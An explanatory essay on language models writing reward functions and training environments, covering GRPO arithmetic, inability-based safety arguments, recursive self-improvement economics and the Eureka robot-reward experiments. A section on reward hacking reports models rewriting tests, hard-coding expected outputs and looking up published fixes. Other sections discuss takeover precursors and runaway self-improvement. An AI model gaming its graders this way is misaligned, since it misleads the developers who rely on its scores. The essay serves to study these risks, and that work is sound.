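# Language models that write reward functions and training environments, and how much skill this takes

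## Rewards, training environments and the question of skill

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its behaviour. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it does) so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The method has become central to how the leading AI companies train large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. For this training, somebody has to keep supplying tasks, environments in which the model can attempt them, and ways of scoring the results.

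Engineers and contractors have written most of this training material, but language models now write a good deal of it too, including the code that computes the scores. Sometimes a model writes material that it will later train on. How much skill this takes matters to a dispute about AI safety. A common argument holds that a model that can't automate AI research can't drive its own runaway improvement. That argument is flawed if writing good training material takes much less skill than research and is enough to make the next model substantially better.

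### One bug, 64 attempts

Suppose a Python library contains a bug. A developer copies the faulty version into an isolated file system, gives a language model tools to read and edit files and run commands, and tells it to fix the bug. When the model stops, a script runs the library's tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. The model attempts the fix 64 times, starting afresh each time. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. If 16 of them pass all the tests, the pass rate is 25%.

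A widely used method for turning these scores into changes to the weights is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a mathematics model, also with 64 attempts per question. GRPO compares each attempt's score with the group's average. The average here is 16/64 = 0.25, so a pass counts as 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and a failure as 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the passing attempts and lowers it in the failing ones, in proportion to these numbers. An older method, PPO, needs a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict the expected score. GRPO uses the group average instead, but it has to sample many attempts per question.

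GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which measures how spread out they are:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$ and $A_i$, its "advantage", is the weight it carries in the update. With 16 passes the standard deviation is about 0.43, which turns +0.75 into +1.73 and −0.25 into −0.58. The same arithmetic for other pass counts looks like this:

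| Passes out of 64 | Group mean | Pass, before dividing | Failure, before dividing | Pass, after dividing | Failure, after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.016 | +0.98 | −0.02 | +7.94 | −0.13 |
| 16 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 32 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 48 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 64 | 1 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

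In the top and bottom rows every attempt has the same score, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens most on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard, which is why people who build training tasks care so much about difficulty. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a true pass rate of 2%, a group of 64 attempts has about a 73% chance of containing a success. At 0.5% the chance falls to about 27%, so most groups waste compute.

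In the row with a single pass, the passing attempt has a weight of almost 8, by far the largest in the table. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards what that attempt did, whether it found a real solution or passed by a fluke or a trick. When the score arrives only at the end, GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same weight, so the wrong turns inside a successful attempt become more likely along with the step that fixed the bug. Over many attempts and tasks, such errors tend to average out, provided they aren't systematically connected with passing.

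### Environments, tasks and graders

The environment is the isolated file system, along with its tools and their effects. A task is the instruction to fix the bug together with the check on the result. That check is called the grader, or verifier, and it can be a set of unit tests, a program that compares an answer with a reference, or a language model that marks against a written rubric. The reward function is the code or rule that turns an attempt into a score. In the bug example, the score is 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise. "Training signal" here means all the scores a model learns from, plus the tasks and graders that produce them.

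In older reinforcement learning theory, the environment includes the reward function, and a task is only a particular starting point. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) follow this usage in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. They define an environment as a set of hidden states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a rule for what the agent observes, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In the bug example, the state is everything on the disk and in memory, the actions are the model's text and commands, the observations are whatever the commands print, and the reward comes at the end. Suppliers and AI companies, however, mostly speak of an environment and the tasks inside it, because one simulated spreadsheet program can hold hundreds of tasks.

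Small choices in a task matter more than a newcomer might expect. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), agents in a calendar environment built by the data company Turing succeeded on roughly 90% of tasks when the instruction named each calendar's exact identifier, and on roughly 40% when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language. By the arithmetic above, that change in wording alone shifts how much a model can learn from the task.

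The reward in the bug example is sparse, because the model receives it only at the end and only for complete success. A shaped reward gives partial credit along the way, for instance 0.2 if the code runs at all and more for each test that passes. *DeepSeekMath* tried both approaches. In one, the model received a single score for its finished answer, while in the other a second model scored every step of the reasoning, and each token's weight depended on the steps that followed it. Shaping helps when complete success is so rare that every group would score zero under a sparse reward. But it also gives the model more to exploit, since partial credit can reward behaviour that never leads to a solution.

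Reward hacking is earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. A model might rewrite the tests so that they pass, or write code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that looked up the published solution online or found the fix in later versions of the same code repository, and they named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. Hacks also distort measurements of what models can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completes half the time. It measured length by the time a skilled human needs. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes when METR counted hacks as failures and 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted them as successes.

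### From hand-written rewards to checked tasks

Reinforcement learning is older than language models. A program that learns a video game can often use the game's own score as its reward. Robots have no built-in score, so researchers who trained simulated robots in physics engines such as MuJoCo wrote reward formulas by hand. A formula might reward forward speed and penalize wasted energy and falling over. Researchers also rewarded partial progress, because a robot that moves at random almost never opens a door. They spent a lot of time fixing formulas that produced absurd behavior.

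The rewards used to train language models came at first from judgements of quality. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains against those predictions. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces much of the human comparison with a model that judges answers by written principles. The current wave of reinforcement learning began with o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. Developers have since extended the approach to whole code repositories, imitation websites and office software.

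Li and colleagues describe the change as a move from data engineering to environment engineering. A fixed data set has a fixed difficulty, but the model changes as it learns. Material that is too hard makes training unstable, and material that is too easy soon stops improving the model. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, so that the impossible ones become learnable as training goes on. Another rule of thumb was to drop a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. On this account, tasks become less useful as the model learns from them, so somebody has to keep writing new ones at the edge of what the newest model can do, and language models have started to take over that work.

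### The inability argument and the objection to it

An inability argument is a safety argument that a model cannot cause a given harm because it lacks a capability the harm requires. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the usual structure. A red team, a group of people acting as adversaries, lists the strategies by which a model or its users could cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out any strategy on the list. Developers fine-tune the model on those tasks to make sure that any failure comes from lack of ability rather than lack of practice or poor instructions. The red team must also be about as good at thinking of strategies as real adversaries or the AI systems themselves, because failure on the proxy tasks is no evidence about a workable strategy missing from the list.

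For self-improvement, the missing capability is usually the automation of AI research. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max treats this as one of two precursors to an AI takeover, and counts it as reached when AI systems speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise set off a rapid intelligence explosion. The other precursor is the ability to survive and spread without human support. METR thinks the risk of takeover is likely low if a model lacks both, though it says there may be paths it has not covered. It reasons that a tenfold speed-up would require nearly full automation of the engineering because, at least in some areas, checking, correcting and understanding AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time that writing it would have taken.

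Besides its effect on researchers' hours, training signal can affect how much capability a given amount of computing power yields. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) treats better methods for creating environments as a multiplier on both training compute and the money spent on environments. The essay acknowledges that models that generate their own training environments could cause faster-than-exponential progress, through a mechanism similar to that of automated AI research. It says that this probably won't be very visible in overall progress and that any such effect would probably build up gradually.

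The objection to the inability argument therefore holds only if writing training signal is enough to improve a successor a great deal and is also easier than research. The argument that it is easier starts from solve-verify asymmetry, the fact that many problems are far easier to pose and check than to solve.

METR has made a related criticism of an inability argument from Anthropic. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that the risk was low because its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) replies that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration, for example in a company where AI systems carry out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction of research. METR nonetheless agreed that the risk from Opus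 4.6 was very low, mainly because of outside evidence such as its own evaluations, and the conclusion covers only that model and less capable ones. The criticism is broader than the objection about training signal because it concerns partial automation of any kind, but it allows for the possibility of a model that is poor at research and good at writing tasks.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a condition for runaway improvement. Each gain in a model's research ability raises the productivity of later research, but each advance also makes the next one harder to find. Improvement amplifies itself when the first effect outweighs the second, which the paper expresses as a ratio $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ above 1. The ratio is much like the reproduction number of an epidemic, and crossing 1 does not require any particular level of intelligence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*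 (2026) roughly estimates a related threshold. Under its model, progress at Anthropic would sustain its own acceleration if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark results, raised research productivity by 15%. Even a fourfold uplift from AI, which is very likely an overestimate according to the paper, would imply only 9% per point. The paper states that it has almost no direct evidence for how much each point raises productivity.

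A model can improve its successor without setting off runaway improvement, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes recursive improvement from unbounded improvement. It reports a theoretical result by Zenil that a language model training on its own output cannot improve without limit unless it gains a new kind of component or a continuing stream of signal from outside. The survey counts environments among the possible outside sources, but a test suite written by a model is only partly an outside source. The code runs or fails regardless of what the model predicted, but the model chose what to test, so anything it failed to think of goes unscored.

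### Three measures

The author model is the language model that writes the reward function, task or environment, and the trained model is the language model or robot controller that learns from it. How much a study of machine-written training signal helps us judge the objection depends on how capable the author model is compared with the trained model, what people still supplied, and how large and general the gain was.

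Training tasks are easier to write when the author is stronger than the learner. When a large commercial model writes exercises for a small open one, the small model may simply be catching up with existing knowledge, which does not advance the frontier. In self-improvement, the author is no more able than the model it trains. Writing for a more capable successor is harder still, because the author has to produce tasks that the successor sometimes fails and still grade them correctly.

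People can contribute at many points, and studies don't always make this clear. They may choose the domain, collect the code repositories from which the model makes its tasks, write the instructions to the author model, or supply the training code, the computing power and the separate measure of success that decides which reward function to keep. They may also discard bad tasks. A pass rate of zero, for instance, might mean that a task is hard or that it is impossible, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a person to solve such a task without help before trusting it. An author model that depends on experts at each of these points is closer to a productive assistant than to a source of self-improvement, although METR's example shows that a few high-level human decisions need not slow the work much.

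The gain should be measured on a held-out benchmark, a test whose tasks the training did not use, and it matters how much that benchmark differs from the training material. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning on questions related to two mathematics benchmarks also improved the model on all the other mathematics benchmarks in the evaluation. But one of Barber and Denain's interviewees, the founder of an environment company, thought that mathematics tasks transfer less well to other abilities. Almost any sensible extra training helps a little, so the gain should also be compared with a baseline, ideally the same model trained with the same amount of compute on tasks that people wrote. One round of training provides little evidence about the ratio that defines a runaway. A model that gains ten points from its own tasks in the first round and three in the second has improved recursively,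 but its gains are shrinking.

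## Arguments over how much skill writing training signal takes

People who expect models to improve by writing their own tasks often start from how students learn. A student working through a textbook notices things that confuse her and that she can't yet resolve. She can say what puzzles her and would recognise a satisfying answer, so each confusion could become an exercise. On this argument, a model needs less expertise to choose and formulate a puzzle than to solve it.

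The author model writes tasks slightly too hard for the trained model to solve reliably, along with a grader for each. The trained model learns from its few successes, and its better understanding of the subject lets it write the next batch, including puzzles it could not have understood before. If posing problems stays easier than solving them at every level, models could keep improving without anyone discovering a better training algorithm. Proponents compare this to the work of the human computers of the 17th century, who laboriously did by hand what a better method would have done with far less work.

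### A puzzle with a planted answer

Solve-verify asymmetry is easy to see in the subset-sum problem, where the solver gets a list of numbers and a target and must find which of the numbers add up to the target. Someone can write such a puzzle without having to solve it, for example by listing 14, 23, 31, 47, 58 and 66, secretly choosing 23, 47 and 66, and publishing their total, 136, as the target.

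In a subset-sum problem with 40 numbers, checking a proposed answer takes at most 40 additions. Trying every combination means searching $2^{40}$ subsets, about $10^{12}$, which would take nearly two weeks at a million subsets per second. A 41st number doubles that search but adds at most one addition to the check. Whoever writes the environment can therefore keep raising the difficulty as the model improves. *RLVE* (2025), a set of 400 environments built by experts, adjusts difficulty automatically. In its experiments, this kept a high proportion of problems suitably challenging and made learning more efficient.

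Even this puzzle leaves room for mistakes. In the six-number version, 31, 47 and 58 also add up to 136, so a grader that accepted only the planted answer would mark a correct one wrong. The grader should instead add up the numbers the model proposes. Small numbers also make the puzzle too easy. If all 40 are below 1,000, every total is below 40,000, so on average more than 27 million subsets share each possible total and a solver can find one without much searching. With random 15-digit numbers, the planted answer is almost certainly the only one.

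The puzzle's difficulty also depends on the trained model's tools. A model that can run code would split the list into two halves of 20, compute about a million sums for each half, and look for a pair that adds up to the target. That takes about two million sums instead of a trillion. The puzzle is hard only for a model that has to work without code, though the grader can still use it. *RLVE* defends this kind of restriction by comparing it to teaching a pupil to multiply by hand although a calculator would be faster and more reliable.

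He, Weir and colleagues (2026) extend the idea beyond arithmetic. They assume that, for many tasks, a verifier is easier to write than solutions, and their pipeline produces puzzle generators and verifiers for constraint problems, algorithmic puzzles and spatial reasoning.

### Where checking takes expertise

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, but many are not. Jason Wei gives examples of both in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Anyone can quickly tell whether a large website works, though building it takes a team of engineers years. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet proposed in one sentence would take years to test.

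Wei also points out that preparation can increase the asymmetry. Checking a competition mathematics problem is trivial with an answer key, and checking a program takes seconds with enough test cases, even though reading it for errors is tedious. But the asymmetry compares solving a task with *running* a check, whereas the author model has to *write* the check. Writing the check is trivial for subset-sum, but for a large program it requires foreseeing what could go wrong, which takes knowledge of the subject.

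Sceptics of the claim that writing training signal takes little skill accept that setting up an environment is a narrow skill for an author who already has deep expertise in the domain. But they argue, roughly, that the author has to learn the domain's particulars unless it has a simple measure of success that loses nothing important. They doubt that there is one general skill of working out which lessons to draw from experience, since the right lessons differ between domains.

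They divide the debugging of training runs in the same way. Some debugging skills carry over from one domain to another, such as spotting unstable training, choosing sensible settings and avoiding known software faults. But it takes knowledge of real use to notice that a model scores well only because of a quirk in the environment and that its new skill won't transfer. Suppose a model trained to negotiate with a simulated customer learns that the customer accepts any offer containing an apology. The training curve would look excellent, and only someone who knew how customers behave would suspect a problem.

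Proponents answer that a model can acquire domain knowledge as it writes training signal. Deciding what to learn next may itself be a general skill, and a model that starts with familiar material would reach deeper material when it is ready. Sceptics find this plausible but expect computing power to become the limit, because models need far more practice than people to learn something new. They also think that teaching a skill for the first time would take much more computing power than teaching it again, and that a later model might do better to delegate to a specialist than to learn the skill itself. Capabilities could then still grow explosively, but across many specialised models instead of within one.

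The two sides disagree mainly about whether an author model with little experience of a domain can build a curriculum that teaches it. Subset-sum can't settle this, because there is almost nothing to know about that domain.

### Software design as a test case

Good software design is a better test case, because programmers recognise it but no program measures it. Test suites show whether code works now, but design concerns how hard the code will be to understand and change later, when users want things nobody has anticipated. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Will Brown, who leads applied research at the company Prime Intellect, makes the general point that a trainer may be able to judge an agent's work afterwards without being able to write a complete scoring rule beforehand.

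Models' code shows signs of this gap. In *faul_sname's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous user faul_sname wrote in 2025 that as models got better at writing code that works, they got worse at writing clean code. For a routine graph search, the original GPT-4 might have written clear code that probably failed on any harder problem, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3 would write verbose, brittle code that almost certainly worked. This is one programmer's impression, supported by sample code but no measurements, though it is what one would expect from training on test results alone.

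Other users replied with possible remedies, which differ in how much the author has to know. Bronson Schoen guessed that models write messy code because they never have to maintain it in training. An author model could act on this by asking the trained model to build a program, then giving it a series of change requests and counting how many it completes without breaking anything. The author would not have to define good design, but it would have to invent requests that resemble those of real users, and an author with no experience of long-lived software would probably choose badly. Schoen also wondered whether models would eventually settle on whatever design suits groups of models working together, which might not suit human readers.

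faul_sname expected a solution sooner. Models could already write code reviews that caught many of these faults, so a developer could reward code that the reviewer liked. The training would be fiddly to set up but would need no new technical advance. This supports the low requirement, since the same generation of models that writes untidy code can criticise it. Nathan Helm-Burger, another commenter, asked who would grade the graders, though he regarded better graders as an ordinary engineering problem and blamed companies for cutting corners. He thought the difficulty more serious where no human is qualified to judge the output.

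Another commenter, β-redex, suggested training tasks in which a model proves mathematically that a program has certain properties, and software called a proof assistant checks the proof. These tasks are excellent for training because the checker is very hard to fool. But β-redex conceded that writing down the properties could become the bottleneck, because most real systems may have no short statement of correct behaviour. This is a version of the sceptics' point, because the author of a task must still decide what to check, even with a perfect checker.

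A model can plausibly grade code design better than it can produce it, so the argument that writing training signal takes little skill partly holds here. Detecting the grader's mistakes is harder. If the trained model learns to write code that the grader scores highly but that is no easier to change, the scores will keep rising, and only an outside measure, such as the hours maintainers spend on later changes, would show the problem.

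### Cheap attempts

Wei treats being able to verify solutions as equivalent to being able to create a training environment. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, disagrees in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). He argues that a domain must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of the model can practise in parallel in a simulator that always starts from the same state.

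Patel's example is computer use, in which a model operates websites and office programs. Success is easy to check, because an item was either ordered or not, yet he thinks models have progressed much more slowly there than in coding. He mentions reasons such as a shortage of good visual training data, but emphasizes that computer use is harder to practise. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code repository, whereas a thousand agents trying the same purchase on Amazon would soon be detected and blocked. Developers therefore build imitation versions of programs such as Slack and Gmail, which takes a lot of labour.

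Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once models can build accurate imitations themselves. For computer use, the author model mostly needs to be a good programmer, and it can check its copy against the original. He sees no such remedy for building a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. These happen in the outside world, results may take months or years, and nobody can rerun a campaign a thousand times to see which decision won it. An author model could write a simulated election, but the simulated voters would behave as it believed voters behave, and the trained model would learn to exploit those beliefs.

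AI companies are betting that practice on enough replayable tasks will produce general skills that carry over to such domains. If they are right, an author model could write only tasks with clean checks and still improve its successor at nearly everything. Patel calls this an open empirical question but leans towards doubt, partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, remarked that models trained on short contexts may get worse when serving long ones. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark.

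### Greenblatt's case for gradual gains

In a 2025 essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argued against expecting a jump in AI progress if models soon become skilled enough to write good training signal. He thought better environments drove a substantial part of AI progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvement in them is part of what keeps the existing trend going. If companies now put more effort into environments, they will take it from other projects that were probably almost as useful. He conceded that companies might so far have missed most of the value of good environments, and that progress could then run ahead of the trend, but he saw little public evidence of this.

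Greenblatt doesn't expect a sharp threshold, because he thinks models will be able to help people build mediocre environments before they can build high-quality ones mostly by themselves. A reader commented on the Redwood Research essay that automated environment building looked like a plausible route to self-improvement, and asked how sure Greenblatt was that it was years away.

Greenblatt gave a rough estimate using METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete. He guessed that engineers need a few days to make a high-quality new class of environments, so a model would need a horizon of at least 24 hours at 80% reliability to do this mostly autonomously, with people making suggestions and the model carrying them out. He expected models to reach that horizon in perhaps three years, with substantial gains from automation before then.

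A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, because success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR put even the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below four hours, so that model was far from Greenblatt's mark. Newer models are much stronger, though unevenly. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, company reports show that models such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but have low pass rates on complex debugging. Building an environment involves a good deal of debugging.

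The 80% figure also assumes that a failed environment is a serious problem. If a model succeeds only 30% of the time but can tell which of its environments work, it gets a usable one for about every three it builds, so a shorter horizon would be enough. If it can't tell, one in five of its training environments would be faulty even at 80% reliability. The horizon a model needs therefore depends on how well it recognises its own failures, which the sceptics think requires domain knowledge.

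Money is another reason to expect human experts to stay involved for a while. Greenblatt calculated that a large AI company could reasonably spend a billion dollars on environments, enough for 100,000 at $10,000 each. He suggested that the cost of building an environment could reasonably be of the same order as the cost of training on it. He put the training cost at $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's essay thought this 10 to 100 times too low, and suggested about 100 training steps of roughly 100 attempts each. At Greenblatt's prices, those 10,000 attempts would cost $1,000 to $10,000. If the reader is right, a carelessly written task wastes more money on computing than a cheap author saves in labour, and even if writing tasks were free, the company would save only part of the total cost.

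### When a feedback loop sustains itself

Greenblatt's argument concerns the pace of progress so far. A model's contribution could also grow until progress accelerates without further growth in staff or computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, calls this self-sustaining acceleration and derives a condition for it from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input.

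The main loop runs through algorithmic efficiency, $A$, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Better algorithms raise capabilities, $C$. More capable models add to research effort, $R$, and research produces better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration when

$$\rho \cdot \varepsilon_{R,C} \cdot \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

where $\rho$ is the return to research (the percentage gain in efficiency that each 1% of extra research effort eventually brings), $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the elasticity of research effort to capabilities, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the elasticity of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency. As with the ratio $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$, a value above 1 means that each gain in efficiency leads to a larger one.

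The economists set $\rho$ at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ at about 6.5, measuring capabilities by the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop then needs $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which is the 15% threshold. They get their current estimate of 9% by dividing the log of the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's engineers reported by the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 ($\ln 4 / 16 \approx 0.087$).

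Multiplying the three numbers gives a loop strength of about 0.56, which is too weak to sustain an acceleration. If the elasticities stayed constant, the loop would still multiply the long-run effect of outside inputs on algorithmic progress by $1/(1 - 0.56)$, or about 2.3. This figure is probably too high, because the fourfold uplift is probably overstated. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose. They consider the effect of capabilities on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

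Machine-written training signal could form a second loop, in which better models write better tasks and those tasks produce better models. The paper treats data as an input to capabilities and suggests that models could help design future environments, but it doesn't estimate such a loop. The same mathematics still gives a condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose that 1% more useful tasks raises capabilities by $b$ per cent, and that 1% more capability raises the output of useful tasks by $a$ per cent. The strength of this loop is $a \times b$, and the strengths of all loops that run through capabilities add. If the research loop stood at 0.56, a task-writing loop of 0.44 would be enough. If $b$ were 0.2, for example, $a$ would have to be 2.2. These values of $a$ and $b$ are only illustrations, as nobody has published estimates of either. The paper found very little information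 even about how much AI companies spend on data.

An inability argument based only on research therefore leaves a term out of the sum, and the size of that term depends on how the earlier disagreements are resolved. If an author model can learn new domains as it goes, $a$ could stay high. If it can write good tasks only where clean checks exist, $a$ will fall once it has covered those domains, and $b$ will fall as the trained model runs out of things to learn from them.

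The paper calls a temporary acceleration of this sort a growth spurt. In one example, two necessary processes start out using the same amount of compute. If AI improves only one of them, total compute can't fall by more than half. Some algorithms also have little room to improve, since code that already uses its hardware at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Similarly, a model could write endless excellent tasks in mathematics and programming, but its successor's progress in other areas might depend on skills that those tasks don't teach.

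That limit might not stop the loop altogether. The paper distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output, and only the narrow ones have to improve for the research loop to run. Much algorithm optimisation can be checked easily and reliably, so it is one of the easier areas for a model to write training tasks in. The economists think an acceleration confined to such tasks is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though it could eventually spread to broad capabilities. This could happen, for example, if a narrow system found a much more efficient way for models to learn after deployment.

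Researchers disagree about how much data matters to AI progress. The paper cites Beren Millidge's claim that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, which would make writing training signal a large part of AI research. It also cites Anson Ho and colleagues, who concluded that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the available data. If Ho and colleagues are right, a shortage of data is unlikely to hold capabilities back, and a model that could write unlimited good tasks would contribute less to progress.

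## Experiments on reward code written for simulated robots

Robot simulators are a good place to test how much skill it takes to write a reward, because success is easy to measure and training takes little enough compute to repeat hundreds of times. Rewards designed by people also leave room for improvement. In a 2023 survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners by Serena Booth and colleagues, 92% reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were sub-optimal. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites these figures as a reason to give the job to a language model. Its system, the starting point for most later work, has GPT-4 write reward functions as Python code and improve them over several rounds.

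### How Eureka searches for a reward

Let $A_M(R)$ be the robot controller that a fixed learning algorithm produces when it trains in simulator $M$ with reward function $R$. A separate fitness function $F$ scores the finished controller. Eureka looks for the reward function that leads to the highest score:

$$R^* = \arg\max_R F(A_M(R))$$

For a robot arm that opens a cabinet drawer, $F$ is 1 if the drawer has moved past a set point and 0 otherwise. A controller trained on $F$ alone would almost always receive 0, so the reward function has to give partial credit, for instance for moving the hand towards the handle.

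GPT-4's prompt starts with a general instruction to act as a reward engineer and a description of the task, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible". It also contains the part of the simulator's source code that computes what the robot observes, which a script extracts without any existing reward. This code shows which variables a reward can use, such as fingertip positions or joint speeds. The remaining instructions cover format, such as the requirement that the function return each of its components separately as well as their total.

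GPT-4 then writes 16 reward functions independently. Some of them crash, but even if only a quarter worked, a batch would contain a working one 99% of the time. In practice, the first batch contained at least one that worked for every task.

Eureka uses the PPO algorithm to train a controller with each working reward function, then scores the controller with $F$. GPT-4 receives the code of the best function and a report on its training run, and writes 16 new versions. The search stops after five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran the search five times per task, so a task could take up to 400 training runs (5 searches × 5 rounds × 16 functions).

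The report, which the paper calls reward reflection, lists the value of $F$ and of each reward component at regular points during training. The prompt includes advice on how to read the report. If a component's values hardly change, training cannot optimise it as written, so GPT-4 should rescale it, rewrite it or drop it. Components much larger than the others need scaling down. If the success rate stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function.

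An invented example shows how this works. A robot arm has to slide a puck onto a target 30 centimetres away, and $F$ is the share of attempts that end with the puck within 2 centimetres of the target. The first version of the reward might be:

```python
def reward(hand, puck, target):
    reach = exp(-1 * distance(hand, puck))
    slide = exp(-50 * distance(puck, target))
    return reach + slide
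```

The `reach` component rewards the arm for bringing its hand to the puck, and `slide` rewards it for bringing the puck to the target. Suppose that during training `reach` rises from 0.74 to 0.98, while `slide` never averages more than 0.03. Success stays at 10%, from the times when the hand happened to knock the puck the right way. The factor of 50 is the problem. With distances in metres, `slide` starts at $e^{-15}$, or about 0.0000003, and it barely changes when the puck moves a centimetre closer. The controller can't tell that it is making progress. A revision might be:

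```python
def reward(hand, puck, target):
    reach = exp(-1 * distance(hand, puck))
    slide = exp(-5 * distance(puck, target))
    return 0.2 * reach + slide
```

The same centimetre now adds about 0.01, which is enough to learn from. The smaller weight on `reach` also makes hovering beside the puck less worthwhile.

The paper includes one such revision, for a humanoid learning to run. The speed component rose from about 1 to over 200 during training, while the posture component, which rewarded staying upright, remained at about 3.3. GPT-4 concluded that the posture component had little effect, rescaled both components and added a penalty for energy use. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. GPT-4 needed some understanding of training to do this, but the prompt had already supplied the diagnostic rule.

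### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, from a pole on a cart to pairs of five-fingered hands. Nine tasks came with the simulator Isaac Gym, and 20 came from Dexterity, a benchmark of two-handed manipulation. The human baselines were the reward functions the benchmarks' designers published with the tasks.

According to the paper, Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, since Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, and 24 of 29 is 83%. The normalised score measures improvement over a controller that trained directly on the fitness function:

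$$\frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|}$$

A score of 1 normally means that Eureka did as well as the human reward. Some scores were far higher, including 11.98 for one of the drawer rewards, so the researchers limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The cap keeps a few very high scores from dominating the average, but the floor hides how far below 0 any failures scored.

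The human rewards had an advantage because the benchmarks' learning settings had been chosen to suit them. But Eureka could test hundreds of candidates against the same fitness function used in the final comparison, while the human rewards got no comparable search. The researchers retrained the final reward five times, so luck in a single training run doesn't explain the gain. The experiment only shows that GPT-4 with a large search beats a published expert reward. An expert with 400 training runs might also have improved on that reward.

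GPT-4 was probably not just repeating rewards from its training data. Both benchmarks came out around or after its September 2021 knowledge cut-off, and most of its rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones. Eureka also worked in MuJoCo, a different simulator. After a change to one formatting tip in the prompt, its humanoid scored 7.68, compared with 5.92 with the official reward. Language to Rewards, a rival method in which the model fills in templates written by people, did much worse than Eureka on the complex robots, even though its templates included parts of the human rewards.

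The researchers also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. When GPT-4 received only the values of $F$, without those of the reward components, the average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%. Writing 32 functions in a single round gave worse results than two rounds of 16. Performance dropped when the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the rewards, but Eureka still matched or beat the human rewards on most Isaac tasks. This suggests that a search can make up for much of the skill a weaker model lacks.

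One reward printed in the paper shows that the search can keep code a careful reviewer would probably object to, if the resulting controller scores well. This reward trained a robot hand to turn an object to a target orientation, and its normalised score was 1.45. One component seems intended to reward fingertips for staying close to the object. But because of how the code applies a cut-off at a distance of 0.1, a fingertip at 0.05 counts for about 0.61, while one beyond the cut-off counts for the maximum of 1. A separate penalty of 0.5 for having any fingertip out of range partly offsets this.

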